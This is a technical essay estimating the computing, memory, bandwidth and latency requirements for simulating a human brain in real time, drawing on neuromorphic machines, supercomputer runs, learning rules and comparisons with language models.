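SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, grew out of ideas its designer, Steve Furber, had set out years earlier. Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, estimated that a brain model must handle 10^16 connections per second, at perhaps 10 instructions each. That is 100 petaflop/s (10^17) if one instruction counts as one FLOP. The finished machine has a million processor cores, and its designers hoped to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time.

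The small cortical circuit first ran 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker. The machine was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the circuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Researchers reached real time by redistributing the work for this model over 12 boards with about 10,000 cores in total. At that density, the full machine would hold about 7 million neurons, less than a hundredth of the original goal.

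| Machine | Announced capacity | What it has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (completed 2018) | Up to 1 billion neurons | The 77,000-neuron circuit in real time |
| DeepSouth (Western Sydney University, announced 2023) | 228 trillion synaptic events per second | The announcement gave no result from a brain model |
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | A fruit fly's brain, on 12 chips of the same type |
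| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University, 2025) | Over 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses | A language model and, according to its makers, early simulations of animal brains |

DeepSouth's 2.28×10^14 synaptic events per second falls within the range of 10^13 to 10^15 that Carlsmith's inputs give for a human brain. This explains why news reports called it a brain-scale computer. But a machine can reach that rate by simulating any network with enough spikes, however the network is wired.

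Intel said that Hala Point, which has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, could run its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. In a 2025 study, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran the fruit fly's wiring diagram, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 of these chips, much faster than it ran on conventional computers. At the same density, Hala Point would hold about 13 million neurons, roughly a ninetieth of its advertised capacity, because the irregular wiring of real brains uses up a chip's memory and connections long before its neurons run out.

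Synapse counts are a better measure of these machines than neuron counts. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey can each hold about a thousandth of the 10^14 synapses in low estimates for a human brain. BrainScaleS-2, a German system with analogue circuits, holds only 131,072 synapses per chip, so even the small cortical circuit would need more than 2,000 chips, according to Schöfmann and colleagues.

### From measured runs to real time

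The measured runs give a rough estimate of the hardware that a human-scale network of point neurons would need to run in real time:

rated peak needed = rated peak of the machine × real-time factor × (10^14 ÷ synapses in the model)

This assumes that a machine ten times as large would run the same network ten times as fast, which is too optimistic. It also does not account for differences in firing rate, time step and precision.

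| Run | Rated peak × real-time factor, in petaflop/s | Scaled to 10^14 synapses, in petaflop/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 700 | 70 (7×10^16) |
| IBM Compass, 65 billion neurons | 1,300 | 8,000 (8×10^18) |
| K computer, 2013 | 26,000 | 240,000 (2.4×10^20) |
| Igarashi, 2019 | 2,600 | 11,000 (1.1×10^19) |
| Lu and colleagues, at 7 spikes per second | 8,200 | 17,000 (1.7×10^19) |
| Macaque cortex on 32 GPUs | 7 | 30,000 (3×10^19) |
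| Small circuit on one RTX 4090 | 0.022 | 7,000 (7×10^18) |
| Small circuit on four Graphcore chips | 0.015 | 5,000 (5×10^18) |

Six of the eight results fall between 5,000 and 30,000 petaflop/s. Izhikevich's is much lower, probably because a cluster of 27 processors spends little time exchanging spikes. The 2013 run on the K computer is much higher, partly because its synapses could learn and partly because of its software. Igarashi's run on the same machine needed about a twentieth as much computing power per synapse.

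These figures are much higher than the estimates based on synaptic events, mostly because they are rated peak speeds, and the simulations used only a small fraction of the peak. Carlsmith's range ends at 100 petaflop/s (10^17), and by the operation counts, integrate-and-fire neurons with event-driven synapses need only about 6 petaflop/s. CerebroSim used about 1 per cent of LineShine's peak. In the run by Lu and colleagues, even the busiest part of the calculation used less than 2 per cent of each GPU's peak. At 1 per cent, a machine rated at 5,000 to 30,000 petaflop/s performs 50 to 300 petaflop/s (5×10^16 to 3×10^17) of arithmetic, which is close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

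The measured runs therefore support the operation counts reasonably well as estimates of arithmetic, but a computer chosen on the basis of those counts would be far too slow to run the simulation in real time.

In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on Lu and colleagues' simulation, Wang and Aimone (2024) are more optimistic about existing machines. They point out that the simulation had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine (1,000 petaflop/s, or 10^18 flop/s). The largest supercomputers should therefore be about big enough to model every synapse. That is plausible if the larger simulation runs at the same speed as the original, at least 65 times slower than real time.

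Making the simulation 65 times faster may be harder than making it ten times larger. When Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on four times as many nodes as before, they kept 93 per cent of the ideal speed-up. When they then doubled the nodes to 18,432, the figure fell to 71 per cent because the processors finished their calculations and had to wait for spikes to arrive. Colossus 2's rated speed exceeds every estimate in the table, but nobody has shown that a brain model could use that speed.

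### The missing wiring

None of these simulations thinks or holds a conversation, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. Their builders know roughly how many connections run between two regions, but not which neurons those connections join or how strong they are. If a person's memories and skills depend on which synapses are strong, a network with random synapses has none of them, just as a page of random letters is gibberish even if the letters appear in the same proportions as in English text.

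No one is close to mapping the detailed wiring of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took 1.4 petabytes of images. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $100 in recent work on fish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm mapped. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

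Even a complete map would leave many parameters unknown, as work on the worm has shown, and recordings can't yet supply them all. No method has captured every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Nearly all recordings of the whole human brain are as coarse as those Lu and colleagues used.

People who build these models accept much of this. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, Ruohan Zhang argues that the important question is how much of a living person's brain scientists can observe, rather than how many cells they can simulate. Jianfeng Feng adds that current models reproduce selected features of a brain's structure and function, which fairly describes the model built from his own scans.

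In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported that researchers expected emulations of a whole fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. The institute expects a human emulation to need an entire data centre, and warns that scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

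## Memory, data movement and other measures than petaflops

Aurora, an American supercomputer, does dense algebra more than twice as fast as Japan's Fugaku, at 1,012 petaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s) against 442 (4.4×10^17). But Aurora is about a third as fast as Fugaku at work that involves fetching many numbers from memory and doing little arithmetic on each. On a benchmark of this kind, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Aurora at 5.6 petaflop/s (5.6×10^15) and Fugaku at 16 (1.6×10^16).

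A brain simulation does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, which helps explain why the largest runs have reached only 1 or 2 per cent of their machines' rated speed. Two computers with the same petaflop/s rating can therefore run the same brain model at very different speeds.

### The precision behind a rating

Nvidia rates its Rubin accelerator, also called the R200, at 0.033 petaflop/s (3.3×10^13) in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.13 in 32-bit, 4 in 16-bit, 17.5 in 8-bit and 50 (5×10^16) in 4-bit. A computer rated at 1,000 petaflop/s could therefore contain 30,000 of these chips if the rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, or 20 if it is for 4-bit.

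Precision can also change which of two machines is faster. AMD's MI355X is more than twice as fast as Rubin in 64-bit arithmetic but less than a third as fast in 8-bit. LineShine beats El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic, by 2,198 petaflop/s to 1,809, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on a benchmark that allows most of the work to use fewer bits. El Capitan scored 16,700 petaflop/s (1.67×10^19) on that benchmark, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, while TOP500 (2026) gives LineShine 7,920 (7.9×10^18). LineShine gains less from lower precision because it has only general-purpose processors, without the accelerators that make low-precision arithmetic fast.

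Nobody has established what precision a brain model needs. Carlsmith guessed 8 bits, and Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16 bits for arithmetic. The required precision probably differs between parts of the model. Suppose a point neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so it loses about 1 per cent of its remaining value in each 0.1-millisecond step. In one common 8-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 6 to 12 per cent apart. Rounding to the nearest one would discard the loss every time, and the voltage would never return to rest. In the usual 16-bit format, the gap is at most 0.1 per cent, so rounding would not erase the loss. The sensible compromise is to store synaptic weights in 8 bits and compute voltages in 16 or 32.

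Even then, a brain model may not reach the chip's 16-bit rating, which applies to circuits that only multiply large blocks of numbers. A program that updates scattered synapses one by one has to use the general-purpose circuits, and Rubin's 32-bit rating of 0.13 petaflop/s is a better guide to their speed.

### Where to keep the synapses

A computer that runs a brain model must store the current state of every synapse. With 3×10^14 synapses, that takes 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million gigabytes) if each synapse needs one 32-bit number, or 2.4 petabytes if each needs two. Neurons add little because there are far fewer of them. At 1,000 bytes each, 10^11 neurons need 0.1 petabytes.

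A program also has to record where each synapse leads, which can take far more space than the synapse itself. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the software that simulated 1.86 billion neurons on the K computer. The network had 11.1 trillion synapses and took up 1.07 petabytes, or about 96 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 3×10^14 synapses would need 29 petabytes.

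Much of the overhead comes from spreading the network over many processors. If a neuron has 10,000 randomly chosen targets and the machine has 100,000 processor cores, most cores hold none of its targets and nearly all the others hold just one. Older versions of the software kept a flexible list of the neuron's targets on every core that held any, so on a large machine almost every synapse had its own list, with its own administrative data. Kunkel and colleagues designed a list that shrinks to a single entry when it has only one target, which cut total memory use by up to a factor of four.

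The new version also ran faster, although it did the same calculations. Kunkel and colleagues took this as a sign that the program had been spending much of its time fetching data from memory. Their figure of roughly 10 FLOP per neuron per time-step supports this explanation. At K's rated speed, updating 1.86 billion neurons for one simulated second would take about a fiftieth of a second. Even if each synaptic event took another 100 FLOP, the events would add only half a second, whereas the run took 41 minutes.

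### A worked example

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can move to and from its memory. Suppose that updating a synapse means reading 8 bytes, doing 10 FLOP and writing 8 bytes back, so that each update moves 16 bytes. If the program updates all 3×10^14 synapses every millisecond, real time requires

3×10^14 × 1,000 × 16 = 4.8×10^18 bytes per second.

If it updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, once per second on average, real time requires

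3×10^14 × 1 × 16 = 4.8×10^15 bytes per second.

A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory and moves up to 19.2 terabytes (1.92×10^13 bytes) of data per second. The table shows how many of these chips it would take to supply each resource if the program used them at full capacity.

| Resource | Needed with an update every millisecond | Rubin chips | Needed with one event per second | Rubin chips |
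|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at the 16-bit rating | 3,000 petaflop/s (3×10^18) | 750 | 3 petaflop/s (3×10^15) | 1 |
| Arithmetic at the 32-bit rating | 3,000 petaflop/s (3×10^18) | 23,000 | 3 petaflop/s (3×10^15) | 23 |
| Memory capacity | 2.4 petabytes | 8,300 | 2.4 petabytes | 8,300 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 petabytes per second | 250,000 | 4.8 petabytes per second | 250 |

If the simulation updates every millisecond, bandwidth is by far the tightest limit. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which together move 800 petabytes per second, and the program would need six such sites to get enough bandwidth. Only 750 chips would be needed to meet the 16-bit FLOP requirement, but the simulation would run more than 300 times too slowly on them and might not fit in their memory.

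With event-driven updates, the program runs out of memory capacity before bandwidth or arithmetic. It needs 8,300 chips to hold the synapses, and those chips are rated at 33,000 petaflop/s (3.3×10^19 flop/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, while the synapses need only 3 petaflop/s. Updating 10^11 neurons every millisecond, at 16 bytes each, would use the bandwidth of about 80 more chips, too few to change the result. The program could use fewer accelerators by keeping some synapses in the slower memory attached to ordinary processors. Nvidia's 40,000-chip site has up to 30 petabytes of this memory.

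No program uses the full rated bandwidth. Spikes go to synapses at essentially random addresses, as *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (2022) explains, so the processor cannot predict which data to load into its cache, a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. It also fetches memory in fixed blocks, often of 64 bytes, and wastes most of a block if it needs only 8 bytes. But even at a tenth of the rated bandwidth, the event-driven program would need only 2,500 chips to move its data, and memory capacity would still be the tighter limit.

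Language models have a similar problem. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it needs two Rubin chips. To write 10 tokens per second for one person, the chips must read all the parameters ten times per second, which uses about a tenth of their bandwidth but only 0.02 per cent of their 8-bit arithmetic speed. Companies avoid much of this waste by running many conversations at once, so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for every conversation. Emulations of different people couldn't share memory traffic this way, because each person has different synapses.

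### What limits different kinds of neuron

Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, studied these limits for three published models of brain tissue. They used each model's memory traffic and arithmetic, along with measured properties of an 18-core server processor and a fast network, to predict how the model would run on anything from one processor to 10,000 parallel processes.

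All three models used more than 90 per cent of the processor's memory bandwidth before all 18 cores were busy, so the remaining cores added almost nothing. The type of synapse affected how many cores it took to reach this limit more than the shape of the neuron did. In a current-based model, a spike adds a fixed current to the receiving neuron. In a conductance-based model, the size of the current also depends on the neuron's voltage. Conductance-based models reached the limit with fewer cores, whether their neurons were points or had detailed branches.

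Cremonesi and Schürmann's traffic figures show how much bandwidth biological detail requires. The table scales them up to 86 billion neurons in real time.

| Model | Traffic per neuron per simulated millisecond | Bytes per second for 86 billion neurons | Rubin chips for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, current-based synapses | 8 kilobytes | 7×10^17 | 36,000 |
| Point neurons, conductance-based synapses | 130 kilobytes | 1.1×10^19 | 580,000 |
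| Detailed neurons, conductance-based synapses | 59,000 kilobytes | 5×10^21 | 260 million |

These totals are too high for a whole brain, because the models represent cortical tissue and most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with far fewer synapses. A program can also reduce the traffic by simulating one neuron for several time-steps before moving to the next, which keeps that neuron's data in the cache. However, the predictions leave out long-term plasticity and keeping track of events, which would raise them. Even if each total is ten times too high, the detailed model still needs far more bandwidth than any existing site has.

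### The memory wall

The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth, which engineers call the memory wall, has grown for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amir Gholami and colleagues in which peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of connections between chips by 1.4. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory bandwidth about 10-fold and connection bandwidth about 5-fold.

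Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 0.041 petaflop/s (4.1×10^13) and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the arithmetic speed but only 540 times the memory.

A forecast that extrapolates petaflop/s will be too early if memory limits the brain model's speed. At Gholami's rates, a thousandfold improvement takes less than 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory bandwidth and 41 for the connections between chips. Builders can get more total bandwidth sooner by buying more chips, but then more of the spikes have to travel between chips.

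### Delay between chips

A connection's latency, the time even a very short message takes to arrive, is separate from its bandwidth. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that network bandwidth was never the main limit in their models, but latency always became the main limit on large clusters. Spike messages are short, but every processor has to wait for them before it can continue.

Zanichelli and colleagues name interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity as main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They cite Kunkel and colleagues, whose study is mostly about memory capacity, but they may be right about bandwidth for a human brain, which is much larger than the networks Cremonesi and Schürmann studied. If 10^11 neurons each fired once per second and the program sent a 5-byte address for each spike to every accelerator, each accelerator would have to receive 500 gigabytes per second. Rubin's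 external network connection carries 450 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, so bandwidth would be a problem as well as latency.

A better program would send spikes only where they are needed. This would help least if the wiring were random, because each neuron's targets could be almost anywhere. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (2012) suggests using the brain's hierarchy, in which many connections are local, to reduce the number of computers that must communicate. The savings for a human brain would depend on wiring that nobody has mapped in detail.

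### How fast an emulation could run

Latency also limits how far an emulation could run ahead of real time. A spike in the brain takes time to reach its target, and simulators make use of this. If the shortest delay in the model is 1.5 milliseconds, as it was in the run on the K computer, no spike can affect another neuron sooner than that. Each processor can therefore compute 1.5 milliseconds of activity on its own before it needs to hear from the others. The exchange of spikes then sets a limit:

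greatest speed relative to real time = shortest delay in the model ÷ time for one exchange

Suppose an exchange among thousands of chips takes 50 microseconds. Even if the calculations took no time, the emulation could run at most 30 times as fast as real time with a shortest delay of 1.5 milliseconds, and at most twice as fast with a shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Extra chips shorten the calculations but tend to lengthen the exchange, which is why Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation of a small cortical circuit slowed down when they went from four chips to eight.

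A program could raise this limit by keeping nearby neurons on the same chip. Only the longer connections would then cross between chips, and signals in the brain take longer to travel those. If the shortest signal delay in the brain on any connection between chips were 5 milliseconds, the same 50-microsecond exchange would allow a hundredfold speed-up. Neurons that exchange current directly are harder to separate because they affect each other with almost no delay. They would have to be on the same chip or communicate at every time-step.

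The speed of light sets a looser limit. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a hall 100 metres wide. Even if an exchange took no longer than that, a model with a shortest delay of 1.5 milliseconds could run at most 3,000 times faster than real time. A smaller machine would have a higher limit but would be harder to cool.

The same kind of limit applies to language models, because each token depends on the one before and has to pass through every layer in turn. If the chips that share Llama's 126 layers exchange results twice per layer and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, a token takes at least 1.3 milliseconds. That limits the model to about 800 tokens per second, roughly 240 times the speed of speech.

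These limits apply to the speed of a single mind. A larger computer could run more minds at once without making any of them faster.

### Counting traversed edges

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is an alternative to petaflops that measures communication directly. It comes from the Graph 500 benchmark, in which a computer builds a large random network and then follows the connections (edges) outwards from a starting point until it has reached every point it can.

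Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, argued that traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a suitable measure for brains because moving information is often the bottleneck in large computers, and the brain also spends a lot of its resources on it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge, so it gives the brain the same TEPS as its estimate of synaptic events per second, 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14. The record in 2014, held by the American supercomputer Sequoia, was 2.3×10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of this range. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour and expected this to fall below $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years.

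AI Impacts describes this estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation, but only the comparison with computers is new. The figure for the brain starts from synaptic events, as do the estimates by Carlsmith and others. The comparison does have the advantage of not requiring a guess about how much arithmetic a synapse does.

Following an edge in the benchmark is easier than delivering a spike, though. The search only requires checking whether a connection exists, while delivering a spike also requires a weight and usually a delay. Fast search programs skip many edges that lead to points they have already reached, yet the benchmark still counts those edges. A brain simulation has to deliver every spike, even if another has already reached the same neuron. Finally, AI Impacts points out that the largest benchmark networks had about twenty times as many points as the brain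 has neurons. But those points had only 32 connections each on average, so the brain has five to nine times as many connections in total.

In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts also converts its TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per 0.001 petaflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s), so a computer with the brain's TEPS would have 9 to 337 petaflop/s (9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s). This is about 530 FLOP per synaptic event, more than five times Carlsmith's upper figure, but that ratio is a property of the supercomputers, not of the synapse. If the supercomputers had twice the arithmetic speed and the same networks, the conversion would double the estimate for the brain. The result is best read as an estimate of how large an ordinary supercomputer of that period would have to be to follow the brain's spikes. It is probably too low even for that,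 since the measured simulations imply thousands of petaflop/s.

### Measures closer to the task

Other measures describe a brain model's needs more directly than petaflops do. The table shows each one for the example with 3×10^14 synapses and one spike per second.

| Measure | Needed for real time | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Petaflop/s for synapses | 3 (3×10^15) event-driven, 3,000 (3×10^18) every millisecond | Memory and delay |
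| TEPS | 3×10^14 | Synaptic weights and neuron updates |
| Synaptic updates per second | 3×10^14 event-driven, 3×10^17 every millisecond | How complicated each update is |
| Memory and bandwidth together | 2.4 petabytes, with 4.8 or 4,800 petabytes per second | Delay between chips |
| Real-time factor on a fixed network | 1 or less | Larger or different networks |

Synaptic updates per second are easy to compare with biology, and makers of neuromorphic hardware often quote them. But in this example a time-step program scores a thousand times higher than an event-driven one for the same second of brain activity. Counting only the spikes that arrive removes this difference, but the score still depends on how active the network is. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation processed more than twice as many synaptic events per second of computing time when its neurons fired 30 times per second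 as when they fired 7 times, on the same machine. To be useful, a figure therefore has to be reported with the firing rate, the time-step and whether the synapses can learn.

Memory capacity and bandwidth are the best pair of numbers for choosing hardware. A reader can tell from them that the event-driven example needs 8,300 accelerators rather than one. A full specification should also give the time for one exchange across the whole machine, because capacity and bandwidth aren't enough to determine whether the chips can exchange spikes in time.

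The real-time factor on a fixed network is the only one of these measures that tests the hardware and software together. If two machines run the same 77,000-neuron circuit with the same time-step and firing rates, the faster one is better at that task, whatever its petaflops rating. But the result may not hold for a human-sized network. In Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis, the main limit shifts from memory bandwidth to latency as the number of processors grows, so the machine that is faster on a small circuit could be slower on a large one. A better test would give the real-time factor for several networks of increasing size, up to the largest that fits in the machine's memory. Kunkel and colleagues tested their software on networks that filled the memory because neuroscientists usually use supercomputers for networks too large to fit anywhere else.

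### Where petaflops are still useful

Kunkel and colleagues point out that a program which uses no floating-point numbers has a floating-point speed of zero. SpiNNaker's cores have no floating-point circuits, so its speed by this measure was zero even though it simulated the small cortical circuit in real time.

Petaflops are more informative when a program does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches, as in training a language model or running one for many people at once. Simulating Hodgkin–Huxley neurons takes more arithmetic per byte than simulating point neurons. Izhikevich counts 120 FLOP for each 0.1-millisecond step of one compartment. If the program reads and writes four 32-bit variables each step, it does about 4 FLOP per byte, compared with 0.6 for the synapses in the example. Rubin can do about 7 FLOP in 32-bit arithmetic for each byte it moves, so the program would reach the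 limits of arithmetic and bandwidth at roughly the same point. Cremonesi and Schürmann still attributed about 60 per cent of their detailed model's running time to memory bandwidth, partly because its many synapses and ion channels need so much data.

A FLOP count can also rule out a computer. If a program needs 3,000 petaflop/s to run in real time, a machine rated at 300 in the right precision can't do it, however good its memory is. A machine rated at 30,000 petaflop/s might still be too slow because of its memory.

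## What learning and continuous running add

Most hardware estimates for a human mind leave out two of the four conditions, learning and the ability to run without a forced stop. Learning probably multiplies the arithmetic by about two to four. It can increase the memory needed by much more, because a synapse or parameter that changes may need extra numbers to control how it changes. Continuous running adds little to the FLOP/s. It mainly requires software that stays stable for weeks, which nobody has demonstrated for a brain-scale model.

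### Changes that take milliseconds and changes that take years

Short-term plasticity lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, for example when a burst of spikes uses up a synapse's supply of transmitter. Long-term plasticity changes synaptic weights for hours, days or longer. Neurons also adjust their own ion channels and firing thresholds, and they grow and lose synapses. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines (the small bumps that carry many synapses) disappeared and formed over two weeks. Adult humans gain at most a few hundred new neurons a day, and some studies find far fewer.

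Zanichelli and colleagues omit long-term plasticity from both their scenarios. Without it, an emulated person might still follow a conversation, if the brain holds very recent events in its ongoing activity. But however fast the computer was, the person would not remember on Thursday a new fact they were told on Monday.

### What a learning synapse stores and calculates

In the simplest models of learning, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) applies this idea to single spikes. If a spike arrives at a synapse and the receiving neuron fires a time Δt later, the weight *w* increases:

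Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ₊)

If the receiving neuron fired a time Δt before the spike arrived, the weight decreases:

Δw = −A₋·e^(−Δt/τ₋)

*A* sets the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the change shrinks as the gap between the two spikes grows. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 100 milliseconds produces less than 1 per cent.

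A program can avoid comparing every pair of spikes by giving each neuron a trace, a number that jumps by 1 when the neuron fires and then fades with time constant τ. When a spike reaches a synapse, the program reads the receiving neuron's trace and weakens the synapse in proportion to it. When the receiving neuron fires, the program reads the traces of the neurons that send to it and strengthens the synapses from them. The traces belong to neurons, so this basic rule needs almost no extra memory per synapse.

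It does need more arithmetic, because each synapse now changes when either neuron fires. With 3×10^14 synapses, one spike per neuron per second and 3 FLOP per change, learning takes

3×10^14 × 2 × 3 = 1.8×10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.8 petaflop/s.

If the program also calculates a new exponential for each change, which takes about 10 FLOP, the figure rises to 7.8 petaflop/s (7.8×10^15 FLOP/s). Simulating the same synapses without learning takes 3 petaflop/s, at 10 FLOP per spike.

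Learning may also require more precise weights. If a learning rule changes a weight by 1 per cent at a time, rounding to 8 bits will usually discard the change, just as it discards small changes in slowly decaying voltages. The program then needs more bits or has to round randomly.

More realistic rules need more memory. Plain STDP doesn't capture how learning depends on firing rates and bursts, so some models track several spikes or the calcium that enters the synapse. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed synapses with several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith cites a test in which Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables per synapse to an artificial network, which then ran only 1.5 to 2 times slower. In a brain with 3×10^14 synapses, 30 extra 32-bit variables per synapse would take up 36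 petabytes, fifteen times the 2.4 petabytes in the earlier memory example.

### Carlsmith's budget for learning

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, or 0.01 to 100 petaflop/s (10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s) in total, the same as he allows for transmitting signals. He based this range partly on these learning rules.

| Learning rule | Computation needed | Experts' views |
|---|---|---|
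| Hebbian rules, which include STDP | 3 to 5 FLOP per update | Anthony Zador expected the general outline to be right |
| Gradient descent, the standard method in AI | About twice that of a network that doesn't learn | Three experts favoured estimates in this range |
| Keeping random changes that lead to reward | Less than twice | Blake Richards thought people learn from less data than this needs |
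| Gradient descent that also uses curvature | Far more, and rising steeply with network size | Paul Christiano thought it very implausible in a brain |

His other main argument is that many of the changes are slow. If the human brain replaced its 3×10^14 synapses at the rate suggested by the mouse figures, 4 per cent every two weeks, it would replace about 10 million per second. Even at a million FLOP per replacement, that would take only 0.01 petaflop/s (10^13 FLOP/s).

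But a slow change can depend on fast calculations. Even if a synapse changes only once an hour, a simulation may have to track its calcium every millisecond to determine whether it changes. If each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needed even 1 FLOP every millisecond for this, learning would take 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s (10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s). Erik De Schutter also told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves within tens of minutes. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has many more ion channels than synapses.

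Carlsmith also notes that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. This is weak evidence that learning adds little computation, since a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, and I think the objection about fast hidden variables is a good reason to agree.

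### Measured slowdowns

Neither simulation with 86 billion neurons included long-term plasticity. The 2013 run on the K computer did, but nobody can tell from its speed alone how much learning slowed it down.

The clearest comparison comes from a much smaller network. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a 2006 review of simulation software, reports that the network ran 6.5 times slower than real time on eight processors with fixed synapses. It ran 14 times slower with spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) at the synapses between excitatory neurons, so learning roughly doubled the computing time. That agrees with the operation counts, although such a small network is a weak test of communication between processors.

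Later work suggests that much of the delay comes from moving data. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) reports that memory bandwidth limited the speed of its test network with STDP. In *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues found that the exponentials took up a significant part of each weight update. Replacing them with a table of precomputed values shortened spike delivery time, which includes the weight updates, by only about 5 per cent.

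Better software can recover some of the lost speed. In *Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics* (2021), Bautembach, Oikonomidis and Argyros postponed some of the weight updates and stored recent spikes as single bits. Their program ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than its closest competitor. However, *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) reports that computing time with STDP grew in proportion to the number of synapses, the firing rate and the length of time simulated.

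Wang and Aimone expect learning and detailed dendrites to greatly increase the computing power that future brain simulations need, and they think neurons could eventually need more computation than synapses. They call this speculation, and a twofold slowdown in a small network isn't enough evidence to rule it out.

### Learning from context and learning by changing weights

A language model can use new information without changing its parameters, as long as the information stays in its context, the text it can currently read. The context is large enough for a conversation but too small for a lifetime of experience. Someone who hears or speaks 150 words a minute for 16 hours gets through about 190,000 tokens in one waking day, more than Llama 3.1 405B can hold in its context.

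Simply extending the context would take far more computation and memory. After a year of such days, Llama would have to compare each new token with 70 million earlier ones, which takes about 5.8×10^14 FLOP per new token. Speaking at a normal speed would then take 1.9 petaflop/s (1.9×10^15 FLOP/s) instead of 0.003. The model also stores about half a megabyte of intermediate results for every token in its context. A year's worth would fill 36 terabytes, about 90 times the size of the parameters in 8-bit form.

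The model could instead be trained on what it has experienced. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while only running the model takes 2. To learn from every token at 10 tokens per second, Llama would therefore need 0.024 petaflop/s (2.4×10^13 FLOP/s) instead of 0.008.

Memory rises more than this. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, including a running record of recent changes, so Llama would need 6.5 terabytes instead of 0.4, or 23 Rubin accelerators instead of two. Training only a small set of added parameters takes much less memory. But copies that have learned different things can't share memory traffic, just as emulations of different people can't.

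### How much a model forgets

Training a network on something new often damages what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduced it by using one model as both student and teacher:

1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model that also sees an expert's answer, works out how likely it would have been to choose each token of the student's answer.
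3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The model learns from its own attempts instead of copying text that it would never have written. This changes its weights, so it keeps the ability that an example in its context gave it, even after the example is removed.

A model with 7 billion parameters was taught three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. With ordinary training on expert answers, each skill declined once the model started on the next, but with self-distillation it kept the earlier skills while learning new ones.

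They also tested new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. That is roughly as much text as the day of talk described above. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80 | 80 |
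| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91 | 100 |

Looking facts up worked best, but this test always supplied the right article. A real system would have to find that article, and many skills are hard to look up.

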